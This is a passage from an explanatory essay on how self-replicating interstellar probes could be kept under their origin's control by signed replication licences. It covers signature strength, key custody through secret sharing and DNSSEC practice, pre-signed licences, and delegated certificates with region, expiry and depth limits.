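A forger with no better method can still guess, but the energy needed for computation may limit the number of guesses. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 K, just above the temperature of deep space, this is about 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, enough to erase about 4 × 10^56, or 2^188, bits.

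If each guess erases only one bit, an assumption that strongly favours the forger, a search through 2^128 possibilities would use 2.7 terawatt-hours (all figures here are calculated). That is less than the world's electricity use in an hour, and a Sun-like star emits that much energy in 26 trillionths of a second. Real guesses would take at least tens of thousands of times more energy, but anyone who could harness a star could still break 128-bit security.

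A search through 2^256 possibilities takes 2^256 / 2^188 = 2^68 star-years. If the Galaxy had 10^11 Sun-like stars and the forger captured all their light, the search would last about 3 billion years. The forger would also have to get rid of the heat, and radiating one star's output at 3 K would require a sphere about 0.27 light-years in radius.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so the star-year figure is not a physical minimum for every kind of computer. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards, could in principle test guesses with far less energy.

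Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, reduces 2^256 guesses to about 2^128 steps, but the steps must run one after another. At one step per nanosecond, a single machine would need about 10^22 years. Splitting the search among several machines shortens it only by the square root of their number, so finishing within 1,000 years would take about 10^38 machines. Dividing the Sun's entire mass among that many machines would leave about 17 micrograms for each.

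A 256-bit hash is weaker if the forger can choose both messages. Finding any two messages with the same hash takes only about 2^128 attempts, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A saboteur on the design team could prepare two blueprints with the same hash, one harmless and one without a verifier. The origin would sign a licence for the harmless blueprint, and the probe would accept it for the other one too. A 512-bit blueprint hash raises the number of attempts needed to 2^256 and adds only 32 bytes to the licence.

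### What a forger could do

Once someone breaks the scheme, anyone who knows the method can license any probe to copy itself without limit. The forger can also sign certificates that appoint new signers, and revocations, which order probes to stop accepting a key or a licence. A forged revocation could end copying everywhere, because a verifier that fails closed blocks construction when it has no key left to trust. (A thief who steals the root key gains the same powers without breaking any algorithm.)

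The origin cannot correct this with a message signed under the same scheme. Its order to ignore the forger and the forger's order to ignore the origin would both verify, and the probe could not tell which was genuine.

A forger also has a long time to work. On Earth, a website can replace its certificate every few months, so each key has to resist attack only briefly. A probe and its descendants keep the same root public key, so anyone who captures one of them can spend the next thousand years trying to break that key.

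### Defences for a machine nobody can recall

The simplest protection is to require two signatures from unrelated schemes on every licence, certificate and revocation, so that a forger would have to break both. CIRG encourages such combinations for ordinary systems. SLH-DSA and ML-DSA would be a reasonable pair. Their signatures would total less than 55 kilobytes, which a probe would receive in about 75 minutes even at 100 bits per second.

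The two schemes must have no components in common. Both hash the message before signing it, so if they used the same hash function, one weakness in it could break both. ML-DSA uses a function from the SHA-3 family, and SLH-DSA has a version that uses the SHA-2 family. A proof that P equals NP would still break any pair if it came with a fast algorithm. Requiring two signatures also adds a second check that could wrongly reject a genuine licence, and a bug in either check could end the expansion.

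Oversized parameters protect against faster computers and modest improvements in known attacks. They add almost no burden to a probe, but how much they help depends on the scheme. Doubling a hash from 256 to 512 bits squares the work of guessing, while doubling an RSA key hardly slows a quantum computer. With structured lattices, the designer has to choose what to enlarge, because Anthropic's algorithm gains most when the blocks get bigger. ML-DSA keeps its block size fixed and adds more blocks. No increase in size would have helped much against a flaw like MD5's, because the attack did not rely on guessing.

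The usual answer on Earth is to make algorithms replaceable. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* defines this "crypto-agility" as the ability to replace algorithms without rebuilding the systems that depend on them. Replacement is slow even on Earth, where US agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt new signatures on their most important systems.

Letting a probe update its signature algorithm also creates a weakness. An order to change the algorithm needs a signature, and if that signature uses a scheme that has been broken, a forger can send an update first and install their own public key. An update able to replace the checking software could also remove the check. A genuine update could take centuries to reach the most distant probes, and a forger near them could act before it arrived.

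Requiring two schemes fixes part of this. If one breaks, the other still protects the order to replace it, as long as the origin acts before the second one breaks. The designer could also let updates add signature requirements but never remove them. A forged update could then stop copying but not permit it, which fits the choice to fail closed. However, a buggy or malicious addition would be permanent.

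Some schemes avoid hardness assumptions. In the simplest one, the origin and a single verifier share two secret numbers, a and b, and the origin tags each message m with the remainder when a × m + b is divided by a prime p. Suppose p is 101 and a forger sees one message with its tag. That leaves 101 possible pairs of secrets, each of which gives a different tag for any other message. The forger can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right, however powerful their computer is.

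A realistic version would use a prime of about 128 bits. The forger can test a guess only by presenting it to the verifier. The chance of success after a billion years at a billion guesses a second works out to about 1 in 10 trillion. In 1990, David Chaum and Sandra Roijakkers extended this kind of security to full signatures, so that many verifiers with different secrets can check the same signed message and none of them can forge one that the others would accept.

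A machine that copies itself has difficulty giving each copy a different secret. If the secret were in the blueprint, every probe would share it, and an intruder could learn it by opening one. If the parent generated a new secret for its child, the parent would have it and the origin wouldn't, so the parent could license the child without the origin. The origin could send the secret by radio, but would have to encrypt it with another secret that the child already held. Sealed modules from home would work, but they would need the same century-long deliveries that made artificial "vitamins" impractical. Each secret also protects only a limited number of messages.

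Unconditional security is more practical for links between the origin and a few signing stations that the origin builds and supplies. The stations would still need ordinary signatures to license the probes around them.

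## Keeping the origin's root key safe for thousands of years

Even an unbroken signature scheme offers no protection once the wrong person has the private key. ML-DSA can regenerate a whole private key from a 32-byte seed, which fits on one line of handwriting, so the root key is easy to both store and steal.

The origin can lose control of the key in four ways:

- A fire, a war or a failed memory chip destroys every copy.
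- A thief copies the key, perhaps without anyone noticing.
- The people who lawfully hold the key use it to sign licences they have no right to issue.
- The institution that keeps the key dissolves, and nobody who understands the key takes over.

Protecting the key against one threat often makes it more vulnerable to another. Extra copies protect against fire, but each copy can be stolen. Cutting the key into seven pieces and requiring all of them makes theft harder, but losing any one piece destroys the key. Requiring many people to agree to every signature makes misuse harder, but a few holders who refuse or have died can block every licence. A rule for appointing successors keeps the institution going, but whoever controls the appointments eventually controls the key.

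Cutting the key itself into pieces is also less secure than it looks. A thief with six of the seven pieces of a 256-bit key has only about 37 bits left to guess, and a modest group of computers could search those 137 billion possibilities.

### Splitting the key into shares

Cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a better way to divide a secret. It starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each person a point on a curve.

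The toy private key from earlier, 7, can serve as the secret. Suppose the origin wants three holders, any two of whom can recover the key. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11.

1. The origin picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. It gives each holder one point on the line. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the values are 10, 2 and 5, and these are the shares. The origin then erases the line.
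3. To recover the key, holders 1 and 2 compare their shares. From 10 to 2 is a step of −8, which is the same as 3 when counting in elevens. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

A thief who has only holder 2's share knows that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. Exactly one such line exists for each of the 11 possible secrets, so the share reveals nothing about the key, however powerful the thief's computer is.

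Two points determine a line, and four points determine a cubic curve, so a scheme that needs any four of seven shares uses a cubic with three random coefficients. The shareholders can lose three shares and still recover the key, while a thief with three shares learns nothing about the key.

The table compares several arrangements over a single decade. It assumes that each copy or share has a 1% chance of falling into a thief's hands and a separate 1% chance of being lost, that these events are independent, and that the decade begins with everything safe. (The figures are arithmetic.)

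| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the origin loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Seven complete copies | 1 in 15 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Any 4 of 7 shares | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Any 5 of 7 shares | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| All 7 shares | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 15 |

Requiring four of seven shares balances the risks of theft and loss, because four thefts expose the key and four losses destroy it. The reasoning for failing closed implies that theft is worse than loss, which favours five of seven. The threshold also limits misuse by the holders, since dishonest ones must combine enough shares to reach it. With four of seven, any four holders who collude can still sign a licence that a probe can't distinguish from an honest one.

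### Signing without putting the key together

With Shamir's scheme alone, the holders have to rebuild the key on a machine each time they sign. Anyone who controls that machine for even a moment while the key is there can copy it. A threshold signature avoids this because each holder uses their own share to compute part of the signature, and only these parts are combined.

The toy RSA key shows why this can work. The private key 7 can be split into 3 and 4, with one number going to each of two holders. To sign the message COPY TWO, whose hash was 18, one holder raises 18 to the power 3 and gets 24 (keeping the remainder after dividing by 33), and the other raises it to the power 4 and gets 3. Multiplying these parts gives 72, which leaves a remainder of 6, the same signature that the whole key produced. The probe checks it as before. This version needs both holders, but Shamir's curves extend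 the method so that any four of seven holders can sign.

Quantum computers will break RSA, so the origin needs a threshold version of a newer scheme. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes one for ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature standard.

Hash-based signatures are harder to share. The toy example works because powers of a number combine neatly, and a good hash function has no such structure. The holders could run the hash function jointly under a general-purpose protocol for computing on secrets, but this takes much more work.

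The origin could instead put seven hash-based public keys in each probe and require signatures from any four. Each holder can then sign without any machine needing the others' secrets. But if a thief gets one of the seven private keys, the probes will keep accepting its signatures. For the pair of schemes suggested earlier, a reasonable compromise is to keep the ML-DSA key split among its holders even during signing, and to rebuild the hash-based key briefly inside a sealed machine. A thief who compromised that machine would still lack the ML-DSA signature.

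### Replacing the shares every decade

Over thousands of years, a thief could steal four shares one at a time. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues warned in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995) that ordinary sharing may not be enough for long-lived secrets, because it is secure only if, over the secret's entire lifetime, the thief gets fewer shares than are needed to recover it. They proposed replacing the shares periodically without changing the secret.

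In the toy example, the three holders start with the shares 10, 2 and 5. Each picks a random line that equals zero at x = 0, say 2x, 4x and 10x, and sends every holder the line's value at that holder's point. The lines add up to 16x, which is 5x modulo 11. Each holder adds the values it receives to its old share, and the new shares are 4, 1 and 9. These lie on the line 7 + 8x, which still gives 7 at x = 0.

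Suppose a thief steals holder 1's old share, 10, and ten years later steals holder 2's new share, 1. The line through those points gives 8 at x = 0, which is not the secret, and the thief cannot work out the correction. Proactive refresh leaves the secret unchanged, and therefore the public key too, so it works even though nobody can reach the probes to update them.

One honest participant is enough to make the new shares unpredictable, according to *Pivot* (2026), which uses the same method in a different kind of cryptographic system. But the holders must erase their old shares, because any four from the same decade can still produce the key.

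For a 4-of-7 scheme with a 1% chance of theft per share per decade, the risk in one decade is

35 × 0.01^4 × 0.99^3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^-7.

The 35 counts the possible groups of four, and the chance of five or more thefts barely changes the result. Over 10,000 years, or 1,000 decades, the risk adds up to about 0.03%. Without refresh, the thief's chance reaches 50% after about 690 years and 77% after 1,000. After 10,000 years, the chance that the key is still safe is less than one in a quadrillion. (All of this is arithmetic, assuming independent thefts.)

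These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk per share is 5% a decade instead of 1%, the total risk over 10,000 years rises from 0.03% to about 18%.

Independence between the holders matters even more. The seven holders may use the same model of computer with the same flaw, or live under governments that all fall to the same conqueror. Suppose a shared failure that exposes at least four shares at once has a probability of 10^-5 a year. Over 10,000 years, the risk is about 10%, nearly 300 times the risk from independent thefts. Adding holders would reduce the risk from independent thefts, but it would reduce the risk from shared failures only if the new holders differed from the others in equipment, location and politics.

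### A root key in daily use

The internet has a root key whose keepers face many of the same problems. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, signs the answers, and every chain of signatures leads back to one root key. Servers called resolvers look up names for users and carry the public half of the root key, much as a probe would. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has kept the root key since 2010.

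IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, sets out the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The key is kept inside tamper-resistant computers at guarded sites, and three of seven officers must insert smartcards to activate one of these computers. None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The PIN for every card, 11223344, is published in the policy, so the protection comes from the officers, the safes and the sealed bags.

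A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can recover it. The seven must prove once a year that they still have their shares. If a backup device leaves the chain of custody during distribution, the policy treats the key on it as compromised. Staff must destroy retired private keys and may never archive them.

Each machine contains the complete key and the cards only unlock it, so this is not a threshold signature. A US government diagram from 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows a different plan in which several organizations would each have held a share of the root key itself.

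The officers meet about four times a year for ceremonies that sign the keys for everyday use. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 14 replacements of these officers between 2013 and 2025, for two sites with seven posts each. At that rate, keeping a key for 10,000 years would take about 700 holders in each post.

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic kept the officers from travelling, a common cause that disrupted the ceremonies without exposing any keys. At the ceremony that April, ICANN signed nine months' worth of keys at once instead of the usual three, and it did so again in February 2021. The plan to change the root key every three years also fell behind schedule. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware that protected it.

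ICANN has changed the DNS root key only twice. The old key signs an announcement of the new one, and resolvers that update automatically accept the new key after seeing it published for at least 30 days. ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because data from some resolvers suggested they weren't ready. It took place on 11 October 2018 with little disruption.

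ICANN changed the DNS root key for the second time on 11 October 2026, as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN declared the change complete four days later, while still assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated problems, including one for a user whose router firmware had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it that April.

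Each of the first two keys signed the DNS root for about eight years, although a key's expected life under the policy is five. About 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still hold the one that ICANN revoked in 2019, according to Wessels and Arends. A thief with that old private key might still deceive them, which is a good reason to destroy retired keys. Regular key changes would be much harder for probes, since every announcement would take years to arrive and some probes would miss it.

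Nobody is known to have stolen the DNSSEC root key in sixteen years. This is good evidence of careful work, but only weak evidence that a key can be kept safe for millennia. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 17%. Showing that the risk was below 10^-5 a year would take about 300,000 theft-free years. The 10% figure for common causes is therefore based on a guess that no origin could test before launch.

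### Whether the custodians will last

Refresh depends on somebody being there to do it every decade. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires fit a constant risk of collapse, with a mean of about 220 years. At that rate, an empire has about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, studied hundreds of premodern states and found instead that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The studies disagree about young states, but neither suggests that states become safer with age.

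Companies don't look better. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The Mortality of Companies*, found that publicly traded North American firms had a half-life of about ten years, whatever their age. (Many of them disappeared through mergers, in which case a successor might inherit a share.)

A few institutions last far longer. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi traces its founding to 578 and operated independently until 2006, and the Catholic Church is older still. These examples are little evidence of how likely an institution is to last that long, because they leave out the ones that failed. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so no institution has a record close to 10,000 years long.

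The origin can still keep the key for longer than any one holder is likely to last, provided that holders are replaced. Suppose seven states each hold a share of the key, four shares are needed to use it, and each state faces Arbesman's constant risk of collapse and loses its share if it collapses. If collapsed states are not replaced, there is a 23% chance that fewer than four remain after a century. If the survivors appoint replacements and refresh the shares every decade, the key is lost only when four or more states collapse in the same decade. The risk of that is about 1 in 8,000 per decade, or 12% over 10,000 years. These figures are simple calculations that assume the states collapse independently. Some methods also let the holders change the threshold when they issue new shares, as *PROPYLA* (2017) notes, so the group could grow or shrink with the number of trustworthy candidates.

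Real collapses come in clusters. Around 1200 BCE, the Hittite Empire, the Mycenaean palaces and the trading city of Ugarit all fell within a few decades. Even if a state survives, its officials can forget why they have a sealed box, or a new regime can decide to use what is inside.

### Storage that lasts too long

Engineers have developed storage media that should outlast any state. Jeroen de Vries and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, etched data in tungsten sealed in silicon nitride and estimated from heating tests that it would remain readable for over a million years. Jingyu Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Seemingly Unlimited Lifetime Data Storage in Nanostructured Glass*, wrote data into quartz glass with a laser and extrapolated a lifetime of about 3 × 10^20 years at room temperature. Heating tests speed up chemical decay,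 but they don't measure the risk that an owner will break the disc or throw it away.

For private keys, such durability is mostly a disadvantage. If the custodians can still read a disc in 10,000 years, so can anyone who digs it up. Refresh also requires the holders to erase their old shares every decade, and a permanent medium is designed to prevent erasure. An ordinary memory chip, replaced on schedule, is better for storing the shares.

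Permanent media are much more useful for things that need no secrecy, such as the root public key, the blueprint, the record of licences issued and the instructions for making new ones. The instructions need particular care because people may lose the ability to read them. Clay cuneiform tablets survived for thousands of years, but nobody could read them for most of the last two thousand years.

### Signing everything first and destroying the key

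The origin could avoid guarding a key for millennia by signing a fixed stock of licences before launch and then destroying the key. On a smaller scale, ICANN signed nine months' worth of keys in advance during the pandemic. Its policy allows advance signatures in an emergency and requires staff to guard them and withhold them until they are due.

A full stock of signed licences would be small enough to store. Exploring the Galaxy would take 10^11 replications, which would need 5 × 10^10 licences for two copies each. At 55 kilobytes per licence, including signatures from two schemes, the stock would fill 2.75 petabytes. Keeping this stock instead of the root key would be much safer, because a thief who stole it could license only the listed copies at the listed places and dates, whereas a thief with the root key could license any number anywhere. Lawful holders couldn't create new licences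 either.

This assumes that the origin destroyed the key, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. If the stock of licences is fixed, the origin can do without a key altogether. It hashes all the licences into a single tree, like the tree of one-time keys described earlier. Each probe carries only the top hash, and each licence arrives with 36 neighbouring hashes in place of a signature. The origin has to include a secret random number in every licence, because otherwise anyone who knew the names, places and dates could reconstruct the licence. It must also store the top hash outside the blueprint, because each licence contains the blueprint's hash. If the blueprint contained the top hash, each of the two hashes would have to be calculated before the other.

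In exchange, the origin gives up the ability to correct the blueprint, appoint new signers, replace a weakened algorithm or license a star that wasn't on the list. If it keeps the licences and sends them out one by one, it can still refuse copying by withholding them, but it needs custodians to look after them. If the probes carry the licences, no institution has to survive, but the origin has made every decision at launch, much as it would with a generation counter.

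Probe failures also waste most of a large stock of licences. Suppose each licence is assigned to a specific parent and permits two children, and 80% of the children reach another star in working order. The stock would have to cover about 69 billion probes in the 36th generation alone, but only 0.8^36, or 0.03%, of them would exist. The origin could sign thousands of times more licences to make up for the losses. It could also let any probe use any licence, but then two probes might use the same one.

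A smaller stock looks more practical. At the pace of Freitas's design, with about 425 years to build a probe and perhaps 100 years of flight, ten generations take more than 5,000 years. If the number of probes doubles each generation, starting from one, those ten generations need only 1,023 licences, or about 56 megabytes. The origin could cover that whole period without keeping a private key if it was willing to commit all ten generations to the blueprint it had at launch.

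## Giving distant probes the authority to sign

Licences signed before launch eventually run out or stop suiting what the probes find, and somebody then has to sign new ones. The origin can do this because it already holds the root key, but it is the party furthest from the stars where they would be used.

### Asking the origin at every stop

Suppose that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light in hops of 10 light-years. Each hop takes 100 years, so a line of probes spends 10,000 years travelling to a star 1,000 light-years from home. If every probe has to ask the origin for a licence, the one at the first stop waits 20 years for a reply, the one at the second waits 40, and the one at the hundredth waits 2,000. Together the waits come to

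20 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 101,000 years,

about ten times the travel time. (This is arithmetic and ignores the time needed to build each probe.)

With central signing, probes that travel in hops of h light-years wait a total of D²/h + D years over a distance of D light-years. Because of the squared term, the wait grows faster than the travel time. Over 50,000 light-years, the same probes would travel for 500,000 years and wait for 250 million years.

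The origin could avoid the waits by sending licences without waiting for requests, timed to arrive with the probes, but it would then be deciding about stars that no probe had reached. A licence takes d years to reach a star d light-years away, and the origin's newest information about that star was already d years old when it signed. By the time the licence arrives, the decision therefore rests on information at least 2d years old. The information behind a licence sent on request is no newer, since the request and reply also take 2d years, but it comes from a probe at the star.

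For example, a licence meant to reach a probe at the hundredth stop in year 10,000 has to leave the origin in year 9,000. By then the origin has received reports from no farther than the 81st stop, so it has to name a parent 19 generations beyond the last probe to report. If 80% of probes reach their star in working order, the chance that this parent exists is 0.8^19, or about 1.4%.

### Four places to make the decision

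The alternative is to let someone closer sign. The table compares four arrangements at a star 1,000 light-years out, using the same probes. (The figures are arithmetic.)

| Who signs | Wait for a licence | Age of the local news behind it | Private keys in use across the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin, on request | 2,000 years | 2,000 years | 1 |
| The origin, before launch | None | 11,000 years | None, if the origin destroys the root key |
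| A regional station within 100 light-years | Up to 200 years | Up to 200 years | About 6.7 million |
| The parent probe, one hop back | 20 years | 20 years | About 50 billion |

The 11,000 years are 10,000 years of travel plus the 1,000 years that the star's light took to reach telescopes at home before launch. The number of stations is based on 10^11 stars in the Galaxy and 15,000 within range of each station, with no allowance for overlap between regions. In the last row, each parent is assumed to build two copies and to license its children's copying but not its own.

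Shorter waits require more keys. Halving a station's range halves the longest wait, but the Galaxy then needs eight times as many stations. If each key had a one-in-a-million chance per century of leaking, through theft or a hardware fault, about seven station keys, or about 50,000 parent keys, would leak every century. Each leaked key would be much less dangerous than the root key, provided that its certificate limited what it could sign.

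A policy message from the origin is d years old when it reaches a delegate station near the probe, and a licence sent from the origin to the probe would be just as old. Delegation therefore gives the signer newer local information without making the origin's instructions any older, but the origin can no longer decide each case itself.

Engineers face a small version of this choice within the solar system. *KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated a network of satellites and ground stations at Earth, the Moon and Mars, in which devices had to check that each other's certificates were still valid. These checks added about 24 times as much delay on average when one authority on Earth answered all the queries as when each part of the network had its own authority. The local authorities were subordinate to a root authority on Earth, which still sent out every change.

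This supports regional stations only up to a point. Signals reach Mars in minutes, and the local authorities in the simulation only answered questions about existing certificates, a much smaller power than licensing new machines. Smailes and colleagues also accept that high-security applications may prefer central control despite the delay. They describe an earlier proposal in which devices extend chains of certificates to whichever devices they trust. That system has no central control and no way to revoke a key, so it would be a poor model for probes.

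### Barlow's directed probes

In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), the mathematician Martin Barlow models an expansion that stays under direction from home. The probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light-years. After each hop, a probe takes 1,000 years to build a factory and send out new probes. The frontier therefore advances 100 light-years every 11,000 years, and the probes explore the whole Galaxy in roughly ten million years.

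Earth starts by sending probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years. These become "Level 1 colonies", which contain machines but no people. They send probes to Level 2, and so on outwards. Only some colonies reproduce:

- A "branch node" builds a factory, explores its system and sends out more probes.
- An "end node" builds a factory and explores, but sends out none.

Each colony reports to its parent colony and gets revised instructions from it. Nearby colonies also agree among themselves on which stars to visit. If a probe finds complex life, Barlow would have it report home and wait for instructions from Earth, either after building a factory and exploring the system or without doing anything else.

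Barlow does not explain how a colony would verify an instruction, but certificates fit his tree well. Each branch node could hold a delegate key for licensing branch nodes one level down. End nodes would need neither a key nor a licence to build probes.

A request to a parent 100 light-years away takes 200 years to answer, which adds less than 2% to the 11,000-year cycle. Over 50,000 light-years, travel and construction take 5.5 million years. Licences from parents would add 100,000 years to this, while licences from the origin would add 25 million. (This is arithmetic, with every hop taken as 100 light-years.)

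Near the origin, central signing looks surprisingly practical with Barlow's figures, which assume slow probes and long hops. Over the first 1,000 light-years, waiting for the origin to sign adds 11,000 years to a journey of 110,000 years. The waits equal the rest of the journey only at about 10,900 light-years, compared with 90 light-years for the faster probes with shorter hops. The origin could therefore sign every licence itself for more than a million years before it had to delegate. A designer who assumes that faster probes are always better would miss this advantage.

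Barlow also suggests an approach that would require far fewer signers. Once probes have explored a million or so systems, each branch node could send out about ten complete probes and cover the remaining stars in its patch with reduced probes that cannot reproduce. He estimates that this would cut full replications by a factor of about 1,000, which would bring his total of 4 × 10^11 down to about 400 million. Reduced probes need no licence, and a forger would gain nothing by sending one a forged licence.

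### Passing on the power to sign

Giving each station a copy of the root key would let any station do anything the origin could. *A Cryptographic Study of Some Digital Signature Schemes* compares the better approach to a company seal, which a deputy can use while the manager is away. The seal stands for the company, not its user. If the manager handed over a personal signing key instead, a signature would no longer identify who made it.

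Proxy signatures are one way to delegate signing power without sharing the private key. The original signer writes a warrant stating what the deputy may sign and builds it into a new key. A toy version uses powers of 2 and keeps only the remainders after dividing by 23. The original signer's private key is 7, so its public key is 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128.

1. The origin picks a random number, 4, and computes 2^4 = 16.
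2. It hashes the warrant together with 16. Suppose that the result is 5.
3. It computes 7 × 5 + 4 = 39 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 6. This is the station's signing key. (The divisor is 11 here because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. A probe works out the station's public key from the warrant, the 16 and the origin's public key. It computes 13^5 × 16, which leaves 18. This matches the station's private key, because 2^6 also leaves 18.

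If the station rewrites its warrant to give itself more power and the hash becomes 9, the last step gives 2 instead of 18, and the station's signatures fail. *A Multi-proxy Signature Scheme for Partial delegation with Warrant* also derives a deputy's key from the signer's secret and a random number and requires the signer to deliver that key securely.

The need for secure delivery is a serious drawback for a station light-years away, because the origin has to send a secret by radio. The origin also knows the station's key, so it could sign a reckless licence and blame the station. *Algorithms and Approaches of Proxy Signature* calls schemes with this second weakness "proxy-unprotected". In a protected scheme, the deputy adds a secret of its own. The toy scheme would not be secure against quantum computers either, since Shor's method can recover the 7 from the 13, even when they are replaced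 with numbers of any practical size.

An ordinary certificate avoids these problems. The station generates its own key pair and sends the origin only the public key to certify, so the private key never leaves the station. Proxy signatures can save a little space, but the saving hardly matters for a probe.

Branching probes have to generate their own keys too. If a delegate's private key were in the blueprint, von Neumann's copier would give it to every descendant. Each new probe should instead create a key pair after construction, and its parent should read the public key and certify it before the probe leaves. The certificate should also forbid the probe from licensing itself, because otherwise its verifier would be checking permission that the probe had written.

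### What a certificate can limit

Suppose the origin certifies Station A to license copying within 200 light-years of its star between mission years 20,000 and 25,000. The certificate lets A issue up to 500 licences and appoint one further level of signers. Station A then certifies Station B to issue up to 100 licences in a smaller region, without the right to appoint other signers.

A probe that receives a licence from B should check both certificates and apply the tighter limit each time, so that no station can grant more than it received. The probe accepts only a place that lies in both regions and a date that falls in both periods. If A writes B a certificate for a region of 300 light-years, any part of it outside A's own region has no effect.

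*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) describes a format for internet certificates that allows a certificate to carry extra conditions, and a procedure for checking the whole chain. In an example from *path length constraint* (2025), a root authority sits above a policy authority with a limit of 1, so one more level of authority may follow. The authority at that level has a limit of 0, so it can certify users but cannot appoint anyone else to certify them.

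The depth limit matters more for probes than for websites, because their chains could be extremely long. Barlow expects about 1,000 generations. If each parent certified the next and each had a 99.9% chance of remaining honest, an entire chain of 1,000 would be honest only 37% of the time. A chain of ten would be honest 99% of the time. (This is arithmetic, assuming independent failures.)

With a limit of ten levels, every tenth branch node would have to wait for a certificate directly from the origin. On Barlow's figures, these waits would total 2.55 million years over 50,000 light-years, about a tenth of the delay from central signing at every stop. The origin can use the depth limit to choose how much speed to give up for control.

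IETF's *SPKI Certificate Theory*, an experimental proposal and not an internet standard, lists three options for delegation depth: no control, a yes-or-no permission to delegate, and an integer that sets the maximum number of levels. Its design uses the yes-or-no permission. An integer seems better for probes, since with a yes-or-no permission the origin could allow only one level of delegates or an unlimited number of levels. But an integer limits only the length of a chain, so a station with permission to appoint one more level could still appoint a million signers at that level.

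Some of these limits work even if the delegate is dishonest, and others do not:

| Limit | What a distant verifier can check alone | What depends on the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Whether its own position is inside | Nothing, if the probe's navigation works |
| Expiry | Whether its own clock is past the date | The date on a signature, if the rules rely on it |
| Depth | The number of certificates in the chain | Whether a delegate has lent its private key to someone else |
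| Number of licences | Whether this licence has a permitted serial number | Whether another probe has a licence with the same number |
| Conditions at the star | Whatever its own instruments can detect | Whether the delegate investigated before signing |

The limit on the number of licences is the weakest because no probe can see what a station sends to the others. Station A could also appoint ten stations with 100 licences each, exceeding its own total of 500, and each certificate would look correct on its own. The origin could instead list the permitted child identities in the certificate, so that a verifier could refuse any others, but the origin would again have to plan generations ahead.

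Checking whether a certificate has expired is easy, but choosing its expiry date is hard, because it has to remain valid through its own delivery and until the next one arrives. If the origin renews a station's certificate every 100 years, a station 1,000 light-years away needs one that lasts at least 1,100 years, and a station 50,000 light-years away needs one that lasts at least 50,100. The origin therefore has to trust its most distant delegates for the longest time, and can shorten that time only by revoking their certificates.

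Passing certificates down a chain does not solve this, because the probe still needs an unexpired certificate for every link, including the one from the origin. Certificates could be short-lived if each only had to be valid on the date of the next signature in the chain. But the delegate writes that date itself, so a delegate whose authority had lapsed could backdate its signature.

### If the origin falls silent

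All these arrangements assume that someone at home is still sending certificates. In Barlow's proposal, the Level 1 colonies send Earth the question "Shall we continue?" every 100 years. If 1,000 years pass without a positive answer, they send an order through the tree to stop building self-replicating probes. Barlow mentions carrying on regardless as the other simple option.

His rule has a gap. A colony that loses contact with the rest of the tree never receives the order to stop, so it keeps copying. It would be safer for each colony to time the silence itself, and this costs nothing in speed. Suppose that the origin's last message leaves in year 5,000. A colony 20 light-years away receives it in 5,020, waits 1,000 years and sends the stop order in 6,020. The order reaches a colony 1,000 light-years from home in year 7,000. If that distant colony had been counting for itself, it would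 have received the last message in year 6,000 and stopped in 7,000 as well. (This assumes that the colonies lie in a straight line and relay messages at once.)

Nuclear weapons pose a related problem. Their owners want to prevent unauthorised use, but may also want the weapons to work after the government is gone. The United States fits its weapons with permissive action links, which prevent arming until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for US weapons in Europe in 1962, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If no message arrives, the weapon stays locked, just as a probe that receives no replication licence cannot copy itself.

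People who depend on an unreliable connection may try to weaken such a lock. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said the US Strategic Air Command feared that the codes for its Minuteman missiles might be unavailable in a crisis, so it set them all to eight zeros. He said that until 1977, launch checklists included a step to confirm that setting. The US Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile, which doesn't necessarily contradict him. A probe's designers could be tempted to weaken its lock if they feared losing contact with home more than unauthorized copying.

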